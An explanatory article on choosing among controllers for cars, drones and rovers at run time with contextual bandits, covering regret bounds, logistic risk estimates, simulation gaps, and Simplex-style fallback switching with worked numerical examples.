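# Choosing among AI controllers at run time with contextual bandits, and how safe the choice is

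## Controllers, contexts and bandits: the setup

A controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine, such as a steering angle for a car or a thrust for a drone. Engineers can derive a controller from equations that describe how the machine moves, or they can train one, usually a neural network, on examples. Some machines carry several controllers and switch between them while running. The selector is the component that chooses which controller to use. One way to build a selector that learns is with a contextual bandit algorithm, which observes the current situation, picks a controller, and uses the outcome to choose better next time. Websites use the same family of algorithms to recommend news articles, where a poor choice loses a click, whereas a poor choice of controller can cause a collision. It is therefore important to know what one can prove or measure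 about safety, both while the selector learns and afterwards.

### Why a machine carries several controllers

A trained controller tends to work well in situations that resemble its training data and less well elsewhere. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, describe a car with several lane-keeping controllers. In each controller, a neural network estimates from a camera image how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a conventional feedback rule converts that distance into a steering angle. Networks trained on different images have different weaknesses. One may keep the car in its lane at noon in clear weather but not in heavy rain at sunset, while another does the reverse. The usual remedy is to average their steering angles, which works reasonably well when every controller is decent in all conditions. When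 each controller is good only in certain conditions, the average combines one good angle with several bad ones, so picking a single controller makes more sense.

Speed and caution also conflict. In *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*, Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020) observe that controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) perform well but often lack safety guarantees, whereas controllers from classical control theory offer guarantees under restrictive assumptions and are often slow or overly cautious. They use a bandit algorithm to switch between one controller of each type. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a similar "orchestrator" from 2018, which switched between a policy that maximised reward and one that followed rules inferred from people's behaviour.

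The controllers need not be neural networks. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) gave a simulated drone six hand-designed controllers for climbing to one metre. The fast controllers tracked the target better than the slow ones but overshot it more. The selector observed the payload and the starting state, then picked one controller for the whole flight. In the driving work, the selector can switch controllers during a run because the distance to the car ahead changes.

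### One round of the loop

The name "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of them, does not know which pays best, and can find out only by playing. Each option is an arm, and here each arm is a controller. In a contextual bandit the gambler also gets a hint before each play. Dudik, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, set out the loop in three steps, to which one can add the learning step explicitly:

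1. The selector observes the context, meaning features such as the weather, the road type or the distance to the next car.
2. It chooses one of the *K* arms.
3. The machine runs under that controller, and the selector observes the outcome.
4. The selector updates its estimates, and the next round begins.

Step 3 reveals the outcome of the chosen arm only. If a car takes a wet bend under controller B and stays in its lane, the record does not show how controller A would have handled the same bend. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a program that learns to recognise road signs receives the correct label for every picture, even when it guesses wrong. Training a classifier this way to map contexts to controllers would require running every controller in every context to produce the labels. The two methods also have different aims. According to *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically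 Universal Learning* (2023), a bandit algorithm has to collect a high average reward over time, and accurate estimates alone are not enough.

*Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) shows that a learner that sees only the result of the controller it chose needs about *K* times as much experience to reach the same accuracy, with the same confidence, as one that sees the results of all *K* controllers. With four controllers, that means about four times as many runs, which is a moderate burden in a simulator but a heavy one on a public road.

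In some control problems, the selector can evaluate controllers without running them. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026), the selector can use each observed movement to reconstruct the effect of the disturbance on the machine, then compute how well each unused controller would have performed under the same disturbance. This requires good knowledge of the machine's dynamics. For a camera-based controller, it would also require the images the camera would have recorded along a path the car never drove.

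Without such a replay, the selector has to explore. Exploration means using a controller in order to learn about it, and not because it currently looks best. Dudik and colleagues point out that a learner who keeps choosing the same action has almost no basis for preferring it to another. Their formula for judging an untried rule makes the difficulty exact. Let a policy π be a fixed rule that assigns a controller to each context. Its estimated average reward after *t* rounds is

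$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{r_s\,\mathbb{1}[\pi(x_s)=a_s]}{p_s}$$

where, in round *s*, *x* is the context, *a* the controller in charge, *r* the reward, and *p* the probability with which the selector chose that controller. A round counts only if the policy would have made the same choice, and it then counts 1/*p* times. Suppose the selector uses controller A on wet roads one time in ten. Each of those runs enters the sum tenfold and makes up for the nine in which A sat idle. The estimate is correct on average, though noisy when *p* is small. If *p* is zero the data contain nothing about A on wet roads, and a selector that wrongly dismissed A will never find out. Learning on the real machine therefore involves driving, some of the time, with a controller that may well be the worse one.

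The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a contextual bandit as the case in which the next state of the world does not depend on the action just taken. This assumption suits websites better than machines, because showing somebody the wrong article does not change who visits next, whereas a drone that has just flown badly may still be tilted and close to a wall when the next controller takes over. Pandit and colleagues approximately satisfy the assumption by drawing a new start state for every flight, while *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) drops it and tracks how the machine's state evolves.

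### Risk, regret and a wet road

Counting failures requires a safety specification, which is a checkable rule that a run either satisfies or violates. In the driving work of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, one such rule is that the car must never leave its lane for more than 30 simulation steps. A program can check the recorded run against the rule and return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Anything the rule omits does not count, so a car that stays in its lane but brakes violently at every junction still satisfies this specification.

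The violation probability *v*(*c*, *x*) is the chance that a run under controller *c* in context *x* breaks the specification. It is a probability because the context never describes everything. Two runs on dry roads at noon can differ in what the other drivers do, so one may end in a violation while the other does not.

In an invented example, a car has two controllers and one context feature, whether the road is dry or wet. Half of all runs are on wet roads.

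| Who is in charge | Violations in dry runs | Violations in wet runs | Violations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A always | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Controller B always | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Perfect selector (A when dry, B when wet) | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |

If the owner must use only one controller, B is the better choice, at 6%. A selector that uses the table to choose between the two controllers lowers this to 2.5%, with no further training.

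Cumulative regret is the total loss over all rounds compared with always making the best available choice. When the loss is the risk of a violation, the cumulative regret after *T* runs is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v(c_t,x_t)-\min_{c}\,v(c,x_t)\Big)$$

Over 1,000 runs, "always B" leads to about 60 violations and the perfect selector to about 25, so the cumulative regret of "always B" is about 35. Regret depends on which policies are available for comparison. Dudik and colleagues measure it against the best policy in a fixed set, and even that policy can perform poorly. If the car could not detect a wet road, the best available policy would be "always B", and a selector that followed it would have zero regret while violating the specification in 6% of runs.

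Worst-context regret looks at the policy that comes out of learning, π, and asks how far it falls short in the context where it does worst:

$$\max_{x}\Big(v(\pi(x),x)-\min_{c}\,v(c,x)\Big)$$

For "always B", the worst context is a dry road, where B's violation rate is 8% and A's is 1%, a gap of 7 percentage points. For "always A", it is a wet road, with a gap of 16 points. The measure ignores how often a context occurs, which is its main advantage for safety. If the car is driven in a desert where only one run in a hundred is wet, "always A" violates in 1.19% of runs and the perfect selector in 1.03%. The average difference is only 0.16 points, but the worst-context regret is still 16 points, because passengers on a wet run face a 20% risk where 4% was possible.

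### The Simplex architecture

Engineers switched between controllers for safety long before anyone used bandits to do it. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe Simplex, a design that lets factories and defence systems replace software without stopping. They developed it because operators refused improvements for fear that a faulty update would cause downtime. The standard protection, having several computers vote on each output, did not help. If only a minority of the computers gets the new software, the others outvote it and nothing improves, and if a majority gets it, a bug brings down the whole system. Simplex instead monitors whether the physical plant stays within its safety specifications, which Sha and colleagues define as conditions that exclude any state involving damage or injury. They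 built a demonstration in which a computer balanced an upright pendulum, invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that changes to the software could improve control but not make it worse.

Lui Sha gave the idea its general form in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. The first is fast, but nobody can verify it. It can rearrange the list but not add or remove anything, and its result is easy to check. If the result is wrong or late, a slower, verified program does the sorting. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program has bugs. The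 Boeing 777 has a related arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller builds on control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

Commands to a moving machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether a given command is correct. But one can check whether a simple fallback controller could still keep the machine safe after the command takes effect. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of states from which it can do so the recoverable region, and illustrates it with a rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration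 of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres, and at twice the speed it is 40. The switch has to give the fallback controller control before any command can bring the rover closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance. If the region is correct and the sensors report the true state, the rover never hits anything, however badly the unverified controller behaves. In the original design, the fallback controller then stays in control permanently, but later variants hand control back.

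A contextual selector extends this scheme from one unverified controller to many. It estimates which controller is least likely to violate the specification in the current context and decides whether that controller is safe enough. If the owner of the car in the example tolerates a 2% risk, the selector uses A on dry roads and the fallback controller on wet ones, because B's 4% risk is too high. The Simplex switch relies on a region that engineers computed from the machine's dynamics, whereas the contextual selector relies on violation probabilities estimated from past runs. It therefore needs no equations of motion and can use features such as the weather, but its estimates can be wrong, and it may then fail to switch to the verified fallback in time.

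### Low regret and safety

Most guarantees for bandit algorithms bound regret. Low regret means only that the selector does nearly as well as the best available choice. In the example, that choice still breaks the specification in one run out of forty. Without a fallback controller, learning cannot bring the failure rate below that, because neither A nor B can do better.

A selector with low regret can also have caused violations while it was learning. Suppose it begins by trying each controller 50 times on dry roads and 50 times on wet ones, which is enough to learn which controller is better on each. Those 200 runs produce 16.5 violations on average, 10 of them from controller A on wet roads. A perfect selector would have had 5. If the selector makes no mistakes from then on, its cumulative regret stays at 11.5. After 10,000 runs, that is about a tenth of a percentage point per run, which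 is excellent by the standards of bandit research, but the car has violated its specification about 260 times.

The usual form of the guarantee says even less about any particular stretch of driving. Gohari and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm is sublinear, meaning that its average per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows without limit. How soon it becomes small is a separate matter. The simplest algorithm of Dudik and colleagues has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a regret of at most

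$$16\sqrt{2TK\ln\frac{4T^2N}{\delta}}$$

where *N* is the number of policies it compares. The car in the example has two controllers and four possible policies. With δ at 5%, the bound for 10,000 runs is about 15,700. Since a run can contribute at most one violation, that rules out nothing, and the bound only drops below the number of runs at around 27,000. It has to hold for every possible pattern of outcomes, so actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem does not promise it.

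When the loss measures performance and safety is a separate limit, a selector can also earn low regret by ignoring the limit. Pandit and colleagues show this with a simulated building, where the selector picks a thermostat schedule each day to save energy while keeping discomfort below 10 kelvin-hours (degrees outside the comfort band, times hours). When they gave the limit too little weight, the energy loss fell to 0.057, compared with 0.099 for the best policy that respects the limit, but discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the limit.

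Adding up the violations separately helps only if rounds below the limit cannot offset rounds above it. Many algorithms allow this offsetting because they control the sum of positive and negative deviations from the limit. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a selector that alternates between slightly above the limit and the same amount below it. The sum never exceeds a single deviation, however long the selector runs, yet the selector breaks the limit in half of all rounds.

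## Learning in simulation how risky each controller is

A selector that learns on the road commits real violations while it learns, an average of 16.5 in the earlier example with two controllers. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues move this stage into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. The simulator also lets the learner control the context, so it can generate as many scenes with heavy rain at sunset as it needs, which nobody could arrange on a public road.

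In each round, the learner picks a context and a controller, and the simulator runs the car under that controller for 300 steps. The learner records a 1 if there was a violation and a 0 if there wasn't. After every 25 runs, it refits its estimates of how risky each controller is, and after 1,000 runs it outputs the selector.

### A logistic model of risk

The estimates come from logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Let *x* be a list of numbers that describes the context. For each controller *c*, the model assumes that some unknown list of weights θ gives the violation probability

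$$v(c,x)=\sigma(\theta_c^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weighted sum inside the brackets is a score, which can be any number, and σ turns it into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% risk, a score of −2 about 12%, and a score of −4.6 about 1%. Controller A from the example violates the specification in 1% of dry runs and 20% of wet ones. The model reproduces these rates with a base score of −4.60 and a weight of 3.21 for rain. In wet runs the score is −4.60 + 3.21 = −1.39, which corresponds to a 20% risk.

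Every controller has its own weights, so a run under A carries no information about B. It does carry information about A in other contexts, because the same weights apply everywhere. The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate:

$$\hat\theta_c=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{s:\,c_s=c}\Big(y_s\log\sigma(\theta^\top x_s)+(1-y_s)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_s)\big)\Big)$$

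Here *y* is the recorded 1 or 0, and the sum runs over the rounds in which *c* was in charge. If rain is the only feature, the estimate matches the observed frequencies, so 10 violations in 50 wet runs give 20%. With many features, there are too few runs to match the frequency for every combination of features, so the fitted weights are a compromise.

When a controller has not yet violated the specification, the risk that best fits its record is zero, so the formula pushes its score towards minus infinity. Yet a controller with a true risk of 1% gets through 50 runs without a violation about 60% of the time. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, avoid this problem by limiting how large the weights can become, which keeps every estimated risk above zero. Their method chooses which pairs of language-model answers human raters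 should compare, and Luque-Cerpa and colleagues adapt it to driving. The proof for the driving version assumes that the true weights are bounded, but the printed estimation formula does not limit the estimated weights.

### Choosing the next run

The learner spends its runs where it knows least. To measure this, it builds a matrix for each controller from the contexts in which that controller has already driven:

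$$H_c=\sum_{s:\,c_s=c}\hat p_s(1-\hat p_s)\,x_s x_s^\top$$

where *p̂* is the currently estimated risk in round *s*. This is the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, meaning the matrix of its second derivatives. The uncertainty about controller *c* in context *x* is then

$$u(c,x)=\sqrt{x^\top H_c^{-1}x}$$

and the next run goes to the controller and context for which *u* is largest.

The formula becomes simple if "dry" and "wet" are two separate features. The uncertainty about a controller on one kind of road is then 1 divided by the square root of *n·p*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of runs so far. After 50 runs for each combination, with estimates that happen to be exact, the example looks like this:

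| Controller and road | Violation probability | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|
| A, dry | 1% | 1.42 |
| A, wet | 20% | 0.35 |
| B, dry | 8% | 0.52 |
| B, wet | 4% | 0.72 |

The next run therefore tests A on a dry road. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs, so after 200 dry runs A's value would be 0.71, just below B's value on wet roads.

High curvature, meaning large entries in the Hessian, implies less uncertainty, because the rule uses the inverse of the Hessian. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues mistakenly link it to more uncertainty. If changing a weight slightly makes the fit to the data much worse, only a narrow range of values for that weight remains plausible. Das and colleagues correctly explain that the region of plausible weights shrinks in whichever direction the learner explores.

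A matrix built from one or two runs usually has no inverse. Das and colleagues fix this by adding a small constant along its diagonal. The driving paper includes such a term in its proof but omits it from the printed rule. To save computation, that paper's implementation draws a large sample of contexts and picks the most uncertain combination among them. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse after each run, so the learner does not have to invert the matrix again.

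The rule measures uncertainty about the score, which differs from uncertainty about the risk. Raising A's score on dry roads by its uncertainty, 1.42, increases the risk from 1% to 4%, while raising its score on wet roads by only 0.35 increases the risk from 20% to 26%. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, study a related problem in which a learner experiments for a fixed number of rounds and then recommends one option. They multiply the uncertainty by the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which corrects for part of this difference. With that change, all four values in the table would become about 0.14, and the learner would spread its runs evenly.

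Their experiments also show why it helps that simulated failures are harmless. They first gave the learner 128 options with high success rates, then added 14 that did much worse but revealed more about the unknown weights. With the added options, their algorithms came within one percentage point of the best choice after a few hundred rounds in most trials, whereas the original 128 alone required several thousand. By the same logic, the learner gains more information from each run of a controller that fails half the time in fog than from each run of one that almost never fails in sunshine. On a public road, it would have to avoid most of the riskier runs.

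The learner's choice of contexts matters as well as its choice of controllers. Das and colleagues construct a case in which a learner draws contexts at random and all but one of them have the same features. If there are far more contexts than rounds, the learner will probably never draw the exception. With 100,000 contexts and 1,000 rounds, there is at least a 98% chance that it sees only ordinary contexts with uninformative outcomes. It then fits weights that work for every ordinary context but select the wrong option in the exception. This error hardly changes the average regret, but the worst-context regret includes all of it.

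### The bound on worst-context regret

Theorem 4.1 of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues covers a learner that always runs the most uncertain combination of controller and context. After *T* rounds, its worst-context regret is of order

$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt T}$$

which means at most some constant times this expression. The expression falls slowly: going from 1,000 runs to about 6,400 halves it. The proof does not give the constant a value, so nobody can read off the theorem whether the regret after 1,000 runs is below one percentage point or below fifty.

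The appendix contains a more detailed version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any score is at most

$$C\,q^{3/2}\sqrt{\Big(nd\log\frac{qT}{nd}+\log\frac{T}{\delta}\Big)\,\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda\kappa nd}\Big)\,\frac{\kappa nd}{T}}$$

where *n* is the number of controllers, *d* the number of context features, *q* the limit on the size of the weights, λ the small constant on the diagonal, *C* the unspecified constant, and κ a measure of how extreme the risks can be. Logarithms aside, the bound grows in proportion to *n* times *d*. Going from 5 controllers to 15 triples it, and it takes about nine times as many runs to make up for that.

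The proof first bounds the estimation error. It joins the weights of all controllers into one long vector and uses a lemma from Das and colleagues to bound the distance between the estimated and true vectors. This distance gives more weight to directions where the learner has more data. The error in any score is therefore at most that controller's uncertainty *u* in that context, times a factor that grows only as the square root of log *T*.

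Next, the proof shows that *u* becomes small. It uses the elliptic potential lemma, which limits the sum of the squared uncertainties over all rounds. For example, if there is a single feature that always equals 1 and we ignore the factor *p*(1 − *p*), the squared uncertainty is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. These add up to about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds, an average of 0.0075 per round. With more features the total is larger, but it still grows only like log *T*. The learner always ran the most uncertain combination, so no other combination was more uncertain in that round. Averaged over the rounds, the uncertainty about every controller in every context is therefore at most of order √(log *T*/*T*). Multiplying this by the factor from the first lemma gives log *T*/√*T*. The steepest slope of σ is 1/4, so an error in the score causes an error at most a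 quarter as large in the probability.

The selector must still turn accurate estimates into good choices. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues treat the estimation error and the regret as equivalent at this point, although they are different quantities. A standard argument, which Liu and colleagues write out as a lemma, connects them. Suppose that every estimated risk *v̂* is within ε of the true risk *v*. Let *ĉ* be the controller with the lowest estimate in some context and *c*\* the one that is really safest. Then

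$$v(\hat c)-v(c^*)=\underbrace{v(\hat c)-\hat v(\hat c)}_{\le\,\varepsilon}+\underbrace{\hat v(\hat c)-\hat v(c^*)}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{\hat v(c^*)-v(c^*)}_{\le\,\varepsilon}\le 2\varepsilon$$

The middle term cannot be positive because the selector picked the lowest estimate. The regret is therefore at most twice the largest estimation error, and the rate in the theorem stays the same. If all estimates are within 3 percentage points of the true risks, the chosen controller's risk is at most 6 points above the lowest available in any context. With the risks in the example, the regret would be zero. On dry roads the selector's estimate is at most 4% for A and at least 5% for B, so it picks A, and on wet roads the gap is wider.

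### What the guarantee depends on

Like any bound on regret, the theorem only compares the selector with the best available controller. If every controller violates the specification in 40% of runs in some context, a selector with zero regret does so too. The proof is more useful here than the theorem because it bounds the estimation error for every controller, not only the chosen one. A selector with accurate estimates would therefore estimate the risk of its best option at about 40%, and could switch to the fallback controller if that exceeds a set threshold. However, an engineer would need a number for the possible error to rely on this, and the bound does not provide one because its constant is unspecified.

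The guarantee also assumes that the logistic model is correct, meaning that each feature shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other features. Suppose a controller learned from images of dry days and wet nights. Its risk is 2% in those two conditions and 40% on dry nights and wet days. With "wet" and "night" as the only features, no weights can represent this pattern. Given equal numbers of runs in all four conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 21% everywhere, and further runs do not change it. If a second controller has a 15% risk everywhere, the selector always chooses it, even on dry days and wet nights, when its risk is 13 percentage points higher than the first controller's.

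Adding a feature for "wet and night" would fix this particular case. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues point out that the features can also come from a neural network, with the logistic model applied to its last layer. This allows much more complicated patterns, but the theorem then assumes that the score is exactly linear in those features. At the other extreme, each context could have its own feature. The model could then represent any pattern of risks, but a run in one context would provide no information about any other.

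The proof concerns the average of all *T* successive estimates, but the selector in the experiments uses the last one. In a linear model, the proof would also cover the last estimate, because each new run can only reduce the uncertainty. In the logistic model, the uncertainty can rise again, because the factors *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) depend on the current estimate and refitting can change them for all earlier runs. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using cautious values for these factors, and prove a bound for a final choice that involves no averaging.

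Luque-Cerpa and colleagues reply that the average quickly approaches the last estimate when *T* is large, but early mistakes fade slowly from an average. If a score is off by 5 during the first 100 of 1,000 rounds and exact from then on, the average is still off by 0.5. The last estimate is probably better. Liu and colleagues say that, in their own algorithm, choosing by the plain maximum-likelihood estimate tends to work well in practice but has no guarantee.

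The learner's risk estimates come entirely from the simulator. Suppose that, for every controller in every context, the simulated and real violation probabilities differ by at most η. Then, by the same reasoning as in the last step of the proof, the worst-context regret on the road is at most the worst-context regret in the simulator plus 2η. More simulated runs reduce the regret in the simulator but not the 2η term.

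Establishing a small η is hard. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. For example, a simulator might predict one policy's accident probability to within one in a billion. A new policy could then, with a probability of one in a hundred million, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model this reaction at all, despite its accuracy on the first policy. A selector makes this problem worse because it compares many controllers, each of which may expose different flaws in the simulator.

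Simulation can also make a controller look riskier than it is. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) note in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* that a failure in simulation may be an artefact of synthetic sensor data. Camera-based controllers are especially prone to this, since rendered rain does not look exactly like real rain. Kim and colleagues therefore search recorded real-world data for scenes that match the simulated one and check whether the failure persists. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a more direct test, in which engineers pick representative cases from simulation, repeat them with a real car on a track, and compare the two sets of recordings. Both methods can expose a bad simulator, but they check only selected scenes, while η has to hold for every controller in every context. The driving experiments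 do not measure η either, because the controllers' training images came from the same simulator as the tests.

### Rare violations and the constant κ

The factor κ in the detailed bound is the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

over all controllers, all contexts and all weights that the size limit allows. For a risk of 50% it is 4. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, give the example of online advertising, where about one view in a thousand leads to a click and κ is about 1,000. For a violation probability of 0.0001, or one in 10,000, it is about 10,000.

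The bound contains the square root of κ/*T*. If κ rises from 4 to 10,000, the learner needs about 2,500 times as many rounds for the same bound, for example 2.5 million instead of 1,000, leaving aside the logarithms and holding the other constants fixed. A run with a risk of one in 10,000 almost always ends without a violation, so its outcome provides very little information. Its weight in the Hessian is 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a run that is equally likely to end with or without a violation. The proof assumes the smallest weight for every run, so a single very safe combination of controller and context weakens the bound for all of them, and making one controller safer may therefore worsen the guarantee.

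Faury and colleagues object to this kind of analysis because the logistic curve is almost flat near risks of 0% and 100%. Suppose the safe controller's true risk is 0.01% and its estimated score is too high by 1. The estimated risk is then 0.027%, an error of less than 0.02 percentage points. At a true risk of 50%, the same error in the score would change the estimated risk by 23 points. The proof of Theorem 4.1 uses the curve's steepest slope everywhere, so it allows for an error of 25 points in both cases, which is more than a thousand times the safe controller's actual error.

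More careful proofs use the flat part of the curve. In *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020) prove that, in the long run, cumulative regret grows in proportion to √(*T*/κ\*), where κ\* is the value of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) at the best option. Extreme probabilities therefore make the problem easier. For a single recommendation at the end, and again leaving logarithms aside, Liu and colleagues obtain a leading term of order *d*/√(κ\**T*), with the constant in the denominator instead of the numerator. Das and colleagues believe that the factor √κ in their result is unavoidable, but they measure regret in scores. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues use that result and convert it to probabilities only at the end, so their bound keeps the factor.

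The true gap in probability may therefore be far below what Theorem 4.1 allows, but nobody has yet proved this for the selector. Liu and colleagues study a problem without contexts and leave the contextual case open, though they expect their methods to carry over. Their bound also has a second term, which still grows with κ and shrinks in inverse proportion to *T* to the power of 3/4. This term matters less as *T* grows, but it may well dominate after only 1,000 rounds.

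The curve's flatness also helps only where the best controller is very safe. Worst-context regret may come from a context in which even the best controller fails in 40% of runs. In such a context, κ\* is about 4 and the curve is steep. A small absolute error can also be a large relative one. Over a million runs, a risk of 0.01% means 100 violations and a risk of 0.027% means about 270.

### A thousand runs for 2,100 combinations

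The lane-keeping experiments have 140 contexts, made up of 14 combinations of weather and time of day, 2 road types and 5 distance bands. With 15 controllers, there are 2,100 combinations of controller and context. The learner had 1,000 runs, so it left at least 1,100 combinations untried. A second scenario, with pedestrians, has 700 contexts and 10,500 combinations, and the learner again had 1,000 runs.

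The logistic model estimates each controller's risk in contexts the learner never tried. Each controller receives 67 runs on average, from which the learner estimates one weight per feature. If the context vector had 16 entries, say 14 for weather and time and one each for road type and distance, that would be about four runs per weight. This can be enough to rank the controllers roughly if the model is approximately right, but it cannot show that a controller fails in one particular combination of rain, junction and distance that the learner never tried.

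One can see how much the model contributes by asking what it would take to do without it. Suppose an engineer wants to show, for one controller in one context, that the violation probability is below 0.1%. If it were exactly 0.1%, the chance of *n* runs without a violation would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. For 95% confidence, this chance must fall to 5%:

$$0.999^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

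A single combination therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a violation, or about 4,700 if one violation occurs. Covering all 2,100 combinations separately would take at least 6.3 million runs. Even if all 1,000 training runs were used on one combination and none had a violation, they would only show that its risk is below 0.3%.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report one simulated test drive in which the selector changed controllers as the car crossed a junction and lost sight of the car ahead. Its estimated confidence that the chosen controller would satisfy the specification never fell below 97.83%, a risk of 2.17%. Showing a risk that low for one combination by counting violations alone would take 137 runs without a violation, but each combination had received on average less than half a run in training.

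## When to hand control to a fallback controller, and what driving tests found

A selector with a risk estimate for every controller can also recognise when none of them is good enough. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues use a threshold rule. In context *x*, the selector finds the controller *ĉ* with the lowest estimated violation probability and compares that estimate with a tolerance ε:

$$\text{in charge}=\begin{cases}\hat c & \text{if }\hat v(\hat c,x)\le\varepsilon\\[2pt]\text{fallback controller} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

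A tolerance of ε means the required confidence is 1 − ε, so a tolerance of 2% requires a confidence of 98%. In the sample test drive, confidence fell as low as 97.83%, so with that tolerance the car would have switched to the fallback controller for part of the drive.

### Violations against false alarms

A lower tolerance prevents more violations but causes more false alarms, which are switches to the fallback controller in runs that would have gone well without it. False alarms matter because the fallback controller is slow, and a car that drives slowly whenever it rains is of little use. The earlier example shows how many false alarms come with each violation prevented. Its best controller has a 1% risk on dry roads and a 4% risk on wet ones. Suppose that the selector knows these risks exactly, that the fallback controller never fails, and that half of 1,000 runs are wet.

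| Tolerance | In charge on dry roads | In charge on wet roads | Violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | B | 25 | 0 |
| 2% | A | Fallback | 5 | 480 |
| 0.5% | Fallback | Fallback | 0 | 975 |

Lowering the tolerance from 5% to 2% prevents 20 violations but causes 480 false alarms, or 24 for each violation prevented. Lowering it further to 0.5% prevents another 5, with 99 false alarms for each. In general, handing over a context with risk *p* causes (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms per prevented violation. Even a selector with perfect risk estimates can therefore cause many false alarms, because it cannot predict which of the wet runs will go wrong. An owner who considers a violation 99 times as bad as a false alarm should set the tolerance at 1%.

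Errors in the estimates add to the problem. If the estimate for B on wet roads were 1.9% instead of 4%, a selector with a 2% tolerance would leave B in charge, and the 20 violations would occur again. Such underestimates become more likely as the number of controllers grows, because the selector picks the lowest estimate, and the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose every controller has a true risk of 5% and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A single controller passes a 2% tolerance by chance about 7% of the time. With 15 controllers, at least one passes about 65% of the time, although none should.

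### States from which the fallback controller can recover

The table assumes that the fallback controller always keeps the car safe, but it can do this only if it takes over while the car is still in the recoverable region. If the car needs 40 metres to stop and the selector's confidence drops when a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the switch comes too late, however accurate the risk estimate is.

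The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues checks each command before it reaches the machine, and classes an action as unrecoverable if it would take the machine out of the recoverable region within one time step. If the machine's behaviour is predictable enough, the program can check by simulating one step. Otherwise it can compute all the states the machine might reach in one step. The crudest method shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the machine could move in one step, and calls the fallback controller whenever the machine leaves the smaller region, whatever the command.

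For their simulated rover, Phan and colleagues use the one-step simulation. The rover has 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. A state is recoverable if the shortest sensor reading, in metres, is at least

$$0.2+\frac{v^2}{2\cdot 1.6}+0.01$$

The first term is a safety distance, the second is the braking distance, and the third is an allowance for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. At top speed, the sum is 0.41 metres. The neural controller proposed an unrecoverable action in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points.

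Their second example, a simulated artificial pancreas, has a much weaker fallback. A neural controller doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the fallback controller can only turn the pump off. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so waiting until blood sugar is low would be too late. The check therefore simulates how blood sugar would develop with the pump off, and blocks any dose that would later push it below the safe range.

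Behaviour trees are a scheme from video games for deciding which subprogram controls a character or robot. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, prove a general condition for keeping the machine safe when one of those subprograms is a learned controller. The region from which the fallback controller is safe must extend at least *d* beyond the region where the other controllers may drive, where *d* is a limit on how far the machine's state can move in one step under any of them. No controller can then cross that margin in one step, so the machine stays safe even if the learned controller behaves arbitrarily badly.

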